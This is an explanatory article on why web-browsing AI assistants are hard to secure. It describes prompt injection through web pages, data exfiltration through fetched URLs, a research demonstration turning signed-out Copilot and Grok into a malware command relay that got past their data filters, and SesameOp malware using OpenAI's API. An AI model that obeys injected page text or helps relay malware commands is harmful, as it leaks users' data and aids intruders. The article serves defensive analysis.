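# Why AI assistants that browse the web are hard to secure without removing browsing

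## How an AI assistant reads the web, and who can see it happen

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude and Grok are chatbots that run on language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Early assistants answered only from what their models had learned in training. The big ones can now also request a page at a given web address and read the reply, which is called web fetch. The provider, the company that runs the assistant, usually sends the request from its own servers.

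Web fetch makes an assistant far more useful, but it also exposes the user to risk, because the assistant reads text that strangers wrote and sends requests to servers that strangers run. *Sure, Let AI Browse the Internet*, a short guide from the security research group Zenity Labs, describes how the text can carry hostile instructions and the requests can leak private data. One of its remedies is to remove web browsing entirely. That would work, but users would lose the feature, and most of the difficulty in securing these products comes from trying to keep it.

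### One request, from the laptop to the website and back

Suppose an office worker on a company laptop gives ChatGPT the address of a town council's page about road closures and types "summarise this page".

The message goes first to OpenAI, ChatGPT's provider, over an encrypted connection. If the employer has a network team watching traffic at the company's boundary, the team can see that this laptop connected to a ChatGPT domain, when it connected, and roughly how much data went each way. It cannot see the council's address, which is encrypted with the rest of the message. Some companies get round this with TLS inspection, in which a device at the boundary decrypts the traffic, checks the contents and encrypts it again. The team can then in principle read the prompt, but OpenAI advises organisations to switch inspection off for its public domains where they can, because it can disrupt access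 to the app. A firewall block is blunter and more reliable, and OpenAI lists the domains to block for companies that want to keep ChatGPT's apps off their networks.

The laptop may also keep endpoint telemetry, or records of which program opened each connection. These would show a web browser connecting to ChatGPT, which would look normal.

OpenAI can link a user to the page being read because it has the prompt, the account it came from and the web address to fetch. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says that web search is also available to people who are not signed in. Their requests have no lasting identity attached, but OpenAI still receives the IP address (the network address) behind the connection. The record of what the model does next can be very detailed. OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for developers who build on its models, describes an entry for each search, each page the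 model opens and each search within a page. Developers can also request the complete list of web addresses the model consulted.

The council's web server now receives a visit from OpenAI. Its log shows the time, the page, an IP address belonging to OpenAI and the name ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI uses only for visits triggered by a user's action. OpenAI uses other names for its crawlers, the programs that gather pages in bulk for its search index and for training. So the council's web manager can tell that somebody asked about this page just now, but not who. OpenAI publishes the IP addresses its products use, but according to its *IP egress ranges*, a match on that list identifies only OpenAI's network, not the user or workspace behind the request.

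Other providers work in much the same way. Anthropic uses the name Claude-User for visits on a user's behalf, and Google publishes a list of fetchers that its users trigger. Site owners usually refuse automated visitors through robots.txt, a file that states which of them may read which pages, but compliance is voluntary and varies by provider. Anthropic honours the file even when a user asked for the page, Google's user-triggered fetchers generally ignore it, and OpenAI warns that it may not apply to such visits. A site owner who wants to be certain has to block the provider's IP addresses, which also blocks every honest reader who uses that assistant.

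The council's page then goes back to OpenAI, the model reads it, and the worker gets a summary with a link. If the model read only that page, the link shows the worker its only source. For a broader question, the model often reads more pages than the worker can see, because the answer cites only the most relevant ones.

The employer has a record of a laptop connecting to OpenAI, the council has a record of OpenAI connecting to its website, and normally only OpenAI can link the two. An investigator who obtained both logs could try to match them by time. A match would be some evidence that the laptop's user requested the page if it was an obscure page with one visitor that day, but very weak evidence if the site was busy, because a large provider fetches pages for many people at once.

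| Party | Can see | Normally cannot see | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The prompt, the answer and its citations | Every page the assistant consulted; requests in the background | Their own conversation |
| Employer's network team | Which computer contacted the provider, when, and how much data moved | The prompt and the pages, unless TLS inspection is on | All use of the assistant on the company's network |
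| Provider | The prompt, the account or IP address, each fetch and the answer | The person behind a signed-out session; what else runs on the user's computer | One fetch, one account, or one destination for all users |
| Website owner | The address requested, the time, the provider's IP address and fetcher name | The user, the prompt and the answer | Visits to that one site |
| Police or incident responder | Whatever the other four kept and hand over | Anything that nobody recorded | Little directly; they act through the other four |

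An employer can see more if it also pays for the assistant. Microsoft lets administrators of its workplace Copilot search and audit the exact queries that Copilot derived from an employee's prompt. The employer gets this access through its contract with the provider, and it covers only the company's own workspace. If an employee uses a private account or a signed-out session in a browser tab, the network team sees only what the row in the table lists.

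Providers remove some of these links to protect privacy. Microsoft removes user and company identifiers from the queries that Copilot sends to the search engine Bing. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, the queries OpenAI shares with Bing for business customers carry no account, device or session identifiers and no IP address. This is good for ordinary employees, since a search company has no business knowing who asked, but it also means that nobody downstream of the provider can recognise an abuser.

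### An address is also a message

Reading a web page can send information out as well as bring it in. To read a page, the assistant must first send the page's address to the site, and the address can contain almost anything. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives a harmless example. A user in London asks where to find cars for sale nearby, and ChatGPT offers a useful link to a car-search site with "London" at the end of the address. Opening the link reveals to the site where the user lives.

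OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the web addresses that visitors request. If an attacker can get a model to request an address that contains somebody's email address or a document title, the attacker can read that data in the log. The user may not notice, because an assistant can make the request in the background, while loading an image or previewing a link, and its answer in the chat can look normal. This unauthorised transfer of private data to an outsider is known as data exfiltration, and here it requires only an ordinary request for a page, with no upload or attachment.

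Search queries also carry data. In one of Microsoft's examples, an employee asks Copilot to summarise an internal strategy document about clean energy and to check whether Fabrikam, a made-up company, has announced anything similar. Copilot sends Bing a short query about Fabrikam's clean energy policy, which reveals the document's main theme without sending the document itself. This is a milder risk because the query goes to a known search company rather than a server chosen by an attacker.

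A single tool can therefore both take in hostile instructions and leak private data. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, makes this point about Claude's web fetch tool, which can leak data through the addresses it opens. Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by restricting which addresses their assistants may open.

### Reading without a visit, and what that loses

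An assistant can use a website's content without contacting the site. It can consult a search index built from earlier crawls, or read cached pages, which are copies the provider stored earlier. When the assistant browses live, its request reaches the site at that moment.

Products differ in when they use stored copies and when they fetch pages live. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, runs the web search in its Bedrock service from its own index and cache by default, and says that no request data leaves AWS for retrieval. Google's URL context tool tries a stored copy first and fetches the page live only if it has none. OpenAI's developer tool allows live access unless the developer turns it off.

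If ChatGPT answered the office worker from a stored copy, the council's log would show nothing at that moment, only a crawler's visit some time before. Nor could anyone smuggle data to the site in the address, because no request would reach it. That protection depends on the assistant never falling back to a live fetch. An address that an attacker composes around one person's data will not be in anybody's index, so a tool that tries the cache first and the web second will go to the web for exactly that address, unless another rule stops it. (Google's tool does have such a rule: it opens the addresses it is given and does not follow links inside the pages.)

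Reading stored copies of pages keeps an assistant from leaking data through requests to live sites, but it doesn't protect the assistant from hostile text. A page with malicious instructions in it still has them after a crawler has saved it, as OpenAI warns in *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, its guide to a cache-only setting for organisations.

The same guide describes limits of stored results that show why live browsing is useful. Stored results can be older than the live page, and OpenAI promises no refresh schedule for any particular address. If a user names a page that hasn't been stored, the assistant cannot open it. Small or specialised sites, new pages, pages that rely heavily on scripts, and sites that block crawlers may be missing or incomplete. Live browsing lets an assistant report current facts, read sites it has not seen before, and open the page behind a claim to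 check that the claim is there. A driver asking about road closures needs all of this, because last week's copy of the council's page could mislead them, and an index is likely to cover a small town's website badly.

Another weakness of the cache for an investigator is that its stored results may not include when a page was saved. OpenAI cautions users about this and directs anyone who needs proof of what a page contained at a given moment to official documents or archives.

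An assistant can also work inside a browser. When people run an AI browser on their own computer, the site receives a visit from the user's machine, and the employer's network team sees a connection to that site. The visit no longer carries the label that helps the site owner recognize an assistant. *FP-Agent* (2026) tested seven AI agents that drive real browsers against the bot detection of Cloudflare, a company that shields many websites, and Cloudflare caught only one. The study's own detector caught all seven from the way they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse, but most site owners don't look for those signs. The user also has more at stake, because such an assistant can reach credentials, email and financial accounts, according to *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025).

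### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in a page, email or file that an assistant wrongly treats as instructions. For example, a user asks for a summary of a page that contains an instruction addressed to the assistant, and the assistant follows it. The instruction may be invisible to a human reader.

Older systems also had security problems because they mixed commands with data. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes telephone networks that carried control signals on the same line as the voice, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Phone companies fixed this in the 1980s by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a form that expects a name. Developers can prevent this by passing the form's contents to the database separately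 from the command, so the database never treats the contents as a command.

Language models have no such separate channel. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison with databases is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists. A database treats commands and data differently, whereas a model receives the user's request and the council's web page as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts the next token.

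Providers' software labels each stretch of text as coming from the user, a tool such as web fetch, or another source, and training teaches the model to give some sources more authority than others. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates labels and warnings as useful engineering that creates no hard boundary. To find out why, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined the internal activity of several models. They put the same passages of ordinary web text under each label in turn and trained a simple classifier to tell from that activity which label was in force. Since the wording never changed, the classifier could only learn the trace that the label left. Then they took text phrased like a user's message and labelled it as tool output. If the labels governed how a model represents text, the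 classifier should have rated the chance that the user was speaking near zero. In three of the models the figure was between 79 and 88 per cent, so the style of the text had largely overridden its label.

Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where this confusion was weakest to 70 per cent where it was strongest.

This is strong evidence about the mechanism but weaker evidence about how often such attacks succeed against today's assistants. The attack experiments used OpenAI models from 2025. Ordinary injected commands succeeded in at most 2 per cent of tries against most of these models, and in 26 per cent against one small open model. But an attack that the researchers designed around their theory succeeded in 56 to 70 per cent of tries, which suggests that the models had learned to recognise familiar attacks more than to track who was speaking.

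OpenAI is more optimistic about training. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), it reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, and it expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person would. It also concedes that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the plausible lies that con artists tell, and that a filter is unlikely to spot a lie without knowing the context. David C and OpenAI give similar advice, which is to assume that some attacks will get through and to limit what a misled assistant can do. That seems right even if training works as well as OpenAI expects, because training only makes each attack likely to fail, without the guarantee that the database fix gives, and an attacker can put the same text in front of every assistant that opens a page.

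### A hostile page, or a hostile user

The victim of prompt injection through a web page is an honest user. David C compares the assistant to a "confused deputy", a standard term for a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who has none. OpenAI breaks the attack into a source (a way to influence the assistant) and a sink (an action that becomes dangerous if an attacker controls it, such as opening a link that contains private data). The attacker needs both, so a defender can try to block either one.

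The second problem is that an intruder can use an AI assistant as a relay. An intruder who has put malicious software on a company's computer needs a way to send it orders and collect the results, which is known as a command-and-control channel. A direct connection to the intruder's own server might stand out. If the software can instead ask an AI assistant to open a page on that server, the two can exchange messages through a legitimate service without contacting each other directly. Making the model immune to prompt injection would not prevent this, because the assistant is following requests from its actual user, who is hostile.

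The evidence is also split among several parties. When a hostile page attacks an honest user, the user can share the conversation and has every reason to. The provider may have the text that the page returned and any address that the assistant opened afterwards. The attacker holds the log showing what data arrived, and can change the page after the attack. The employer's network team has almost no evidence, because the whole exchange looks like an employee using ChatGPT.

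When the user is hostile, the intruder controls both the conversation and the website the assistant visits. The network team again sees a company computer talking to a well-known assistant. Endpoint telemetry may show that nobody at the company installed the program that opened the connection, and this may be the victim's only clue. The provider can match the prompt to the fetch, but if the session was signed out, it has no account to identify or close. It may also have no reason to look, because the service is meant to open pages and report what is on them.

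## Copilot and Grok: signed-out browsing misused as a relay

In February 2026 researchers at Check Point, a company that sells security products, showed that an intruder could use two popular AI assistants as a relay. Check Point Research's *AI in the Middle* (2026) describes a test in which a program on a Windows computer exchanged messages with an outside server through the public web pages of Microsoft Copilot and of Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The program didn't sign in to either. (This was the Copilot that anyone can open in a browser, not the workplace version whose queries an employer can search and audit.)

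### The demonstration

The researchers registered a domain and set up a website that looked like a Siamese cat fan club to act as the intruder's server. Their program, which stood in for malware, opened the assistant's public page and asked it to read a page on the cat site, at an address that contained basic information about the computer. Microsoft's or xAI's servers fetched the page, and the assistant's answer included a command that the researchers had planted on it. The program then carried out the command, which was to open the Windows calculator. Security researchers often use the calculator to show harmlessly that an outsider can run programs on a machine.

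As with any relay, the infected computer and the cat site never connected directly. If the police seized the intruder's server, its log would show visits from Microsoft or xAI instead of the addresses of infected computers, which might have let the police warn the owners. Unless the stolen data named the victims, only the provider could trace them.

The assistants' safeguards stopped them from sending data to a bare IP address or an unencrypted site, so the researchers needed a proper domain. Some services also tried to block or clean up requests that too obviously carried sensitive data, but the researchers got past these checks.

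The Hacker News (2026) stresses that the intruder must already have broken into the computer some other way and installed software on it. The relay only lets the intruder communicate with that software afterwards. It can probably carry only small amounts of data, since a web address holds little text, so it would suit short commands and small secrets, such as passwords, better than copying a company's files.

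### Two features that made it possible

Check Point Research set two conditions for the test. The assistant had to work without an account or any other credential, and it had to open any website the researchers controlled, send data to the site in the URL and report the page's contents. Copilot and Grok met both conditions. The researchers do not list the assistants that failed, so the test provides little evidence about whether ChatGPT or Claude would meet them.

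Both features exist for good reasons. Signed-out use lets people ask a single question without giving an email address, or try a product before deciding whether to trust the company behind it. It also suits people on a shared computer in a library. Someone asking about an illness or a violent partner may have a strong reason not to have the question linked to their name.

Fetching arbitrary addresses matters because users often want help with pages that nobody would think to put on an approved list, such as a school's newsletter, a landlord's terms or a small shop's returns policy. Ordinary addresses often contain data too, like the car-search link with "London" at the end, so if a provider refused them all, its assistant couldn't use much of the web.

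The test works only with an assistant that opens any page and doesn't require an account. The provider could close an account used this way, and an assistant limited to approved sites would not have reached the cat club's site.

The relay hardly depends on the assistant's intelligence. Copilot and Grok fetched pages, and a website translator that opens any page for any visitor has much the same two properties. Much of *AI in the Middle* is about a different and more speculative danger, malicious software that uses a model to decide what to do next, such as which files to steal or whether a computer is worth the effort. The researchers concede that such software has had limited practical impact so far, and that ordinary programmed rules could often do the same job. The relay works whether or not such software becomes a serious threat.

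### What defenders lose without an account

Intruders hid behind trusted services long before chatbots could browse. Check Point Research cites Gmail, Dropbox and the note-taking service Notion as earlier examples. According to The Hacker News, the security industry calls this "living off trusted sites". It works because a company can't easily block a service that its staff use all day.

An intruder who sends commands to malicious software through a legitimate online service usually needs an account, which the service can shut down. If the software collects its orders from a shared folder, for example, the storage company can close the account behind the folder once somebody reports it, and every infected computer that relies on that folder loses contact at once. If the software connects with an API key, a secret code that identifies a developer's program to a service, the service can revoke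 the key. If the intruder works through an organisation's subscription, the service can suspend the whole organisation.

None of this catches the intruder, who can open another account the next day. But the infected computers then need a new source of orders, which is difficult to give them if the closed account was their only one. An account also leaves records, such as sign-up details, past logins and sometimes traces of other victims. SesameOp, malicious software that Microsoft described in November 2025, sent its messages through OpenAI's interface for developers. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it connected with valid credentials that the attacker controlled, so defenders could revoke them.

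A signed-out session has no account to suspend, so the provider has to rely on weaker tools. If it ends one conversation, another can start, and the provider has little more than an IP address and some traces of the browser to connect the two.

One is a rate limit. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE, advises services to limit the number and rate of requests each user can make. It suggests counting by user, API key, customer, device "or other authenticated identity", but a signed-out visitor has hardly any of these. The provider can count by IP address instead, but a whole office often shares one, so a strict limit would lock out honest staff along with the infected machine. According to the catalogue, limits also may not stop attacks that need few requests, and passing on a short command needs very few. A limit would work better against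 an intruder trying to move a lot of data in small pieces.

Bot checks use puzzles or the visitor's behavior to judge whether a person is at the keyboard. Check Point Research expected them to catch crude automation, but its own program got through on both sites. *FP-Agent* similarly reports that Cloudflare missed most agents driving real browsers. Providers could make the checks stricter, but legitimate users would then face more puzzles.

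Blocking the destination looks more promising. The provider's servers make every fetch, so the provider can block the cat site for all users at once without knowing who is asking. If the site exists only to serve the intruder, blocking it doesn't affect honest users. The company that hosts the site or registered its domain can also take it down. But somebody has to identify the site first, and the intruder can then register another. If the intruder has hidden the page on a hijacked website, blocking that site also cuts off its real readers who use the assistant.

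Identifying the site depends mostly on the provider's logs. *AI Service Web Interface*, an entry in D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, explains that defenders facing this kind of relay have to shift from watching keys and accounts to watching for automated browsers, suspicious prompts and odd patterns of fetching, and to using the AI service's own records. The provider holds most of that evidence, though the automated browser may leave traces on the victim's computer. A company that suspects one of its laptops would have to ask Microsoft or xAI to look for signed-out conversations from its IP address at certain times, and the records may no longer exist.

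The provider might spot the relay without being alerted to it if many signed-out visitors kept asking for the same obscure site. But a school newsletter might produce a similar pattern on the morning it comes out, so somebody would still have to read the page and the prompts. That would intrude on the privacy of signed-out users, who have chosen not to be identified.

The victim's employer could also block public assistants on its network. The analysts quoted in CSO Online's *Hackers can turn Grok, Copilot into covert command-and-control channels, researchers warn* (2026) advise against blocking AI outright. They recommend that companies list the AI tools in use, set rules for approving them, and monitor the traffic for signs of automation. In the same article, Sakshi Grover of the research firm IDC says that companies are more exposed than many realise if they allow unrestricted access to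 public AI services without inspection, identity controls or strong logging. A company could act on this by giving staff an assistant that they sign in to at work and blocking the public pages of the others. This would disrupt employees much less than losing AI altogether, though some would lose the assistant they prefer.

### Why there is no obvious bug to patch

Check Point Research describes the relay as a "service-abuse class of issue" and contrasts it with memory corruption, a traditional software flaw. Malformed input makes a program overwrite parts of its own memory, which can let an attacker take control. No honest user needs the program to do that, so the developer can correct the code and check that the attack now fails without removing a feature people use.

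In the relay, by contrast, every part works as its makers intended. Microsoft and xAI designed their assistants to take a question from a user who hasn't signed in, open a page and report what is on it. An office worker asking for a summary of the cat club's page and a malicious program fetching its next command can send almost the same request. The requests differ in purpose, which the provider cannot observe directly.

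A patch would have to block a specific behaviour, and honest users rely on all the ones it would be likely to block. If the assistant refused to repeat computer commands from web pages, it could no longer help someone follow a guide to fixing a printer. Refusing addresses that carry long strings of data would break many shopping and booking links. If the assistant opened only pages that a crawler had already seen, it would miss new and small sites. Requiring users to sign in would exclude people who have reasons to stay anonymous.

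Of these rules, only the sign-in rule would bring back an account to close. An intruder could try to fit the messages to whatever the assistant still allowed. A provider can realistically only make the relay slower, more expensive and easier to notice, so there is no clear point at which it could announce that the problem is fixed.

People also disagree about who should prevent this misuse. Check Point Research wants changes from both providers and defenders, but it asks a lot of providers: stronger controls on web fetch, compulsory authentication, and tools for companies to see and control which outside addresses the models open. Microsoft emphasised the victim's defences. According to Techzine's *AI platforms open new route for malware campaigns*, a Microsoft spokesperson said that attackers on a compromised computer will always try to use any available service, including AI services, and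 recommended layered security to prevent infections and limit the damage afterwards.

Microsoft is right that an intruder who lost access to Copilot would turn to something else. But by the same argument, a storage company would not have to close accounts that distribute orders to infected computers, and few people would accept that. A provider can reasonably ask whether its service is an easier relay than the alternatives. A service that can cut an intruder off only by blocking one site after another is worse in this respect than one that can also close the intruder's account.

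### What Microsoft and xAI changed

The researchers reported their findings to both companies. In a post about the work, Check Point says Microsoft confirmed the findings and changed "Copilot's web-fetch flow" to address the behaviour. Very little else is public. Intelligibberish's *Researchers Turn Copilot and Grok Into Secret Malware Command Channels* (2026), an article on a small news site, reports that Microsoft did not specify what it had changed.

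Copilot might now refuse some addresses, strip data out of them, or check harder for automated visitors. Each would affect the relay and honest users differently, and outsiders cannot tell which Microsoft chose. Check Point does not mention repeating its test after the change. With an ordinary software flaw, an administrator can usually look up a public identifier and the version that contains the fix. Here customers have only the word "changes" to go on. Microsoft may have a good reason to withhold details that would help intruders get around the fix, but its customers have to trust that the fix works. Copilot's later sign-in rule is easier to judge because it again ties use to an account that Microsoft can close.

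Less is known about Grok. Check Point mentions no reply from xAI, and Intelligibberish reported three days after the research came out that xAI had not commented publicly on any changes. xAI could still have changed Grok without announcing it.

### Has anyone used it?

When Check Point published the research, it had not seen criminals or spies use the method in active campaigns. The researchers supplied the computer, program and website for the test themselves. The company's post ends by promoting a product that inspects traffic to and from AI services, which is a reason to discount its predictions about how fast the threat will grow. That commercial interest is a weaker reason to doubt the test, at least for Copilot, because Microsoft confirmed the findings. Only the researchers' own account supports the Grok result, though nothing about it looks implausible.

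MITRE ATLAS added the method to its catalogue on 30 June 2026 and rates it "Demonstrated", a step below "Realized", which is for techniques attackers have used in real incidents. PromptRiskDB, which republishes the catalogue's data, lists the route through developer interfaces as "Realized" and cites SesameOp as the case.

Several reports of malware that uses AI services followed in the autumn of 2026, but they do not describe the services being used as relays. *New x47.c Windows Botnet Weaponizes xAI Grok, AI API Draining* (Arghire, 2026) describes a botnet, a network of infected computers under one operator's control, that uses Grok to choose from a set of predefined actions, not to carry messages to and from a website. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, which consults DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini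 before selecting its next action.

These programs generally need credentials, so the usual controls on accounts and keys apply again. *When command and control moves into model APIs* (Neely, 2026) discusses an analysis by Cisco's security group Talos of a program that can consult the same four models. The attacker has to supply the credentials, so the providers could interrupt the program through account controls as well as rate limits and refusals. Talos had not confirmed that anyone had used it against real victims. *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims' OpenAI Keys for AI Queries* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another program, which can fall back on its victims' API keys. OpenAI or the victim can still revoke a stolen key, although doing so also interrupts whatever the victim was using it for.

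The most similar work to the Copilot and Grok test is Darktrace's *Living off the AI* (November 2026), which shows how an intruder could misuse the memory stores of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, as a covert channel. Both are security vendors' demonstrations, not attacks on real victims, but Darktrace's demonstration relies on stored memory instead of web browsing.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an intruder using signed-out browsing as a relay outside a test. This is only mildly reassuring, because victims would have trouble noticing it and the providers, who are best placed to notice, don't have to publish what they find. Still, the autumn cases suggest a simpler explanation for the lack of reports. People who write malware seem quite willing to use API keys, including stolen ones, and may not yet have needed a channel that works without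 them.

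## SesameOp: what network monitoring can and cannot detect

The relay through Copilot and Grok was a researchers' test, but a real intruder had already used an AI company's service as a go-between. Microsoft's incident responders found this in July 2025 while investigating a break-in that had lasted several months, and Microsoft published an account that November. The intruder's aim was long-term espionage, and the malicious programs used included SesameOp, a backdoor (a hidden program that lets an outsider control a computer). SesameOp received its commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, which let developers build custom assistants on OpenAI's models. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program use another company's service directly, without a web page.

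SesameOp used the Assistants API as a message store, without browsing the web or using a model. The intruder left a command in an OpenAI account, and the program on the victim's computer collected it, carried it out and posted the result in the same account for the intruder to read. As in the Copilot and Grok test, the intruder and the victim's computer never connected directly, but SesameOp required an account and the test did not.

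After Microsoft shared its findings, OpenAI disabled an API key and an account that the intruder had apparently used. The account had made a limited number of API calls and had never used a model. It seems unusual for an account to keep storing messages without using a model, and only OpenAI could search for other accounts that did this. SesameOp also created a record in the account named after each infected computer, so OpenAI's data might have helped to find other victims. Microsoft doesn't say whether anyone used it for that. OpenAI planned to retire the Assistants API in August 2026, but many other online services can store messages.

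The victim's network team could see only that company computers were connecting to OpenAI. Network teams have several standard ways to detect malicious traffic, but all of them work less well when it goes to a popular AI service.

### Judging a connection by its destination

The cheapest method is domain reputation. Security companies score domains by factors such as their age, their owner and whether they have hosted malware, and a firewall blocks those that score badly. This takes little staff time and doesn't require reading employees' messages. It can work well against an intruder's own server. The operators of NIK C2, a toolkit for controlling infected computers, can query OpenAI's models through a victim's machine, but they still send their orders from their own servers. *NIK C2* (Raghuprasad, 2026) lists the address and domain of one server that was active, so defenders can block it.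 Domain reputation would not block SesameOp's traffic, which went to OpenAI's own domain. That domain rightly scores well, because the score rates OpenAI rather than its customers.

An allowlist is stricter because it blocks every destination that nobody has approved. A company whose developers build on OpenAI's models has to approve OpenAI's API, which would also let SesameOp's messages through. But the list can differ from machine to machine. A developer's laptop may need the API, but a payroll server almost certainly doesn't, so an attempt by the server to reach it is a clear warning. Akamai, which sells internet infrastructure and security, recommends restricting unnecessary access to AI services in this way.

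The main drawbacks of an allowlist are the staff time needed to keep it current and the software it can break. An accounting program, for example, may stop working properly when its maker adds an AI feature that contacts a new address. Microsoft doesn't say whether SesameOp's victim had any ordinary use for OpenAI's API, so outsiders can't tell whether an allowlist would have stopped the malware.

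Both methods usually depend on seeing the destination's name, which is becoming easier to hide. An encrypted connection normally begins with a message that gives the site's name unencrypted. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues), which became an internet standard in March 2026, describes a way to encrypt that message too. This protects people from anyone spying on which sites they visit, but it leaves a company's filter with only a shared name that belongs to the hosting firm.

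The effect is small so far. Telnet Networks, a Canadian reseller of network monitoring equipment, cites a 2025 measurement of 0.06 per cent of connections and doesn't expect companies to notice much difference for two to four years. *Encrypted Client Hello* (Ullrich, 2026) notes that a network team can resist the change by blocking the directory records that carry the encryption keys, though this also disables QUIC, a newer protocol for web connections. *Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations* (Campling, Vixie and colleagues, 2026) adds that companies can turn the feature off on computers they manage. That doesn't help with employees' own devices, or with programs that use their own encryption software and offer no such setting.

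### Size and timing

Without decrypting anything, a network team can look for a computer that contacts the same service every few minutes all night, or one that uploads far more than others on the network. This is less intrusive than reading messages, but it is a weak test here because a command to malware can be very short and plenty of legitimate software also connects on a schedule. Akamai observes that companies increasingly tolerate machine-generated traffic as they adopt AI agents.

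Still, an eavesdropper can sometimes work out the topic of an encrypted AI conversation from the size and timing of the traffic. Assistants often send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it, and encryption preserves the relative size of each piece. To test what this reveals, *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) put 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering to 28 models, mixed with more than 11,000 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the size and timing of the replies. For 17 of the models, the paper estimated that the method could pick out 5 to 20 per cent of the money laundering conversations with no false alarms if only one conversation in 10,000 was on that topic.

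An employer could in principle use the same method to look for malware, but a network team rarely has recordings of an intruder it hasn't caught, whereas the researchers had thousands of examples of the topic they were looking for. SesameOp never asked a model for an answer, so it produced no such replies to measure. The estimate of no false alarms is also uncertain, since a test with fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions per model can't rule out one false alarm in every 10,000 conversations. Providers have also begun to disguise these patterns, and they are right to, because the same leak could let whoever runs a café's wifi learn that a customer is asking about an illness.

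### Decrypting the traffic

TLS is the standard encryption for web traffic. To inspect encrypted traffic, a company first sets its computers to trust certificates it issues itself. When a laptop connects to OpenAI, the inspection device responds in OpenAI's place with one of those certificates. The device can then read the traffic before passing it on over a second encrypted connection.

SesameOp encrypted its messages before sending them, so an inspector would have found valid requests to OpenAI containing unreadable text. The API key attached to the requests would have been more useful. A company that knows which keys belong to its own developers has good reason to investigate an unfamiliar one, even if it can't read the messages.

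Some providers can do a similar check themselves. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes a system in which the company's inspection device attaches a list of approved organisations to each request for Claude. Anthropic then refuses any request from an account outside those organisations, including requests made with an API key. Had SesameOp used Claude with the intruder's own key, this rule would have cut it off on any network that enforced it. (It would not help if the intruder had stolen one of the company's keys.)

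OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes a similar list for ChatGPT workspaces, but its instructions apply the list to chatgpt.com, not to the separate address that developers' programs use. Companies need another rule to block signed-out use. Both providers' systems work only if the request passes through the company's network device. Anthropic's guidance for government customers warns that a request from a laptop outside the network carries no list, so it isn't restricted.

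Inspection has other drawbacks. ChatGPT's desktop and mobile apps accept only certain certificates, to prevent interception, so a company that inspects traffic has to reconfigure the apps on every device before they will work properly. OpenAI requires inspection for its workspace control, but elsewhere it advises companies to switch inspection off for its domains where they can.

The larger drawback is the loss of privacy, since the device can expose everything employees type, including questions about their health or a dispute with their manager. Telnet Networks notes that Ontario employers with 25 or more staff must by law have a written policy on electronic monitoring, and that Canada's privacy commissioner asks whether a less invasive method would achieve the same end. Checking keys and accounts is less invasive than reading prompts, but the device still has to decrypt the traffic to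 check them.

The device also gathers the whole company's decrypted traffic in one place, which makes it a valuable target. The US National Security Agency published an advisory on the risks of inspection, and in *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019), the US cyber security agency CISA encourages administrators to follow it.

Once a company has decrypted its traffic, it can run content rules, which search for things like card numbers, passwords or oddly formatted requests. Akamai found malware that such a rule could catch. The malware sent requests to an address in the format many AI services use, but the address belonged to a server the malware's makers had rented from the Chinese cloud company Tencent. The requests lacked the key, model name and list of messages that a genuine request contains. They stood out when Akamai compared them with its customers' traffic to 151 AI addresses, which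 all followed roughly the same format.

SesameOp used OpenAI's real service and had to send requests that the service would accept, so they would have passed a format check. A rule against unreadable text might have flagged them, but it would also flag legitimate programs that send images and documents to a model in encoded form, and someone would have to investigate each alert.

### Why an accurate detector can still be wrong most of the time

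Suppose, using invented figures, that a large organisation has 200,000 ordinary assistant sessions and 50 malicious ones a day. If its detector catches 99 per cent of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the ordinary ones, it raises about 50 true alarms and 2,000 false ones a day, so only about 2.4 per cent of the alarms are true. If analysts spent ten minutes on each alarm, one day's alarms would take about 340 hours, or more than 40 people working full time.

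Catching every malicious session would add only half a true alarm a day on average, so it would hardly improve the detector's usefulness. The false-alarm rate matters far more, as the table shows for the same invented organisation.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 24,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 2,000 | 2.4% |
| 0.8% | 1,600 | 3.0% |
| 0.025% | 50 | About 50% |

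A rate of 1 per cent is a fair assumption. *Network-Level Guardrails against Supply-Chain Vulnerabilities in Agentic Systems* (2026) reports 0.8 per cent for a specialised detector that looks for attacks in the network traffic of AI agents' tools, and more than 12 per cent for the best general-purpose language models on the same task. Those rates come from a research test and might be quite different on a company's ordinary traffic. Assuming fifty malicious sessions a day also favours the detector. If a single infected computer checked for orders once a day, about one alert in 2,000 would be real.

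A sensible team would group the alerts by computer. If all 50 malicious sessions came from one machine, that machine would trigger about 50 alerts in a day, while most others would trigger none or one. The team could then miss most of the malicious sessions, as the classifiers in *Whisper Leak* missed most of their targets, and still find the machine.

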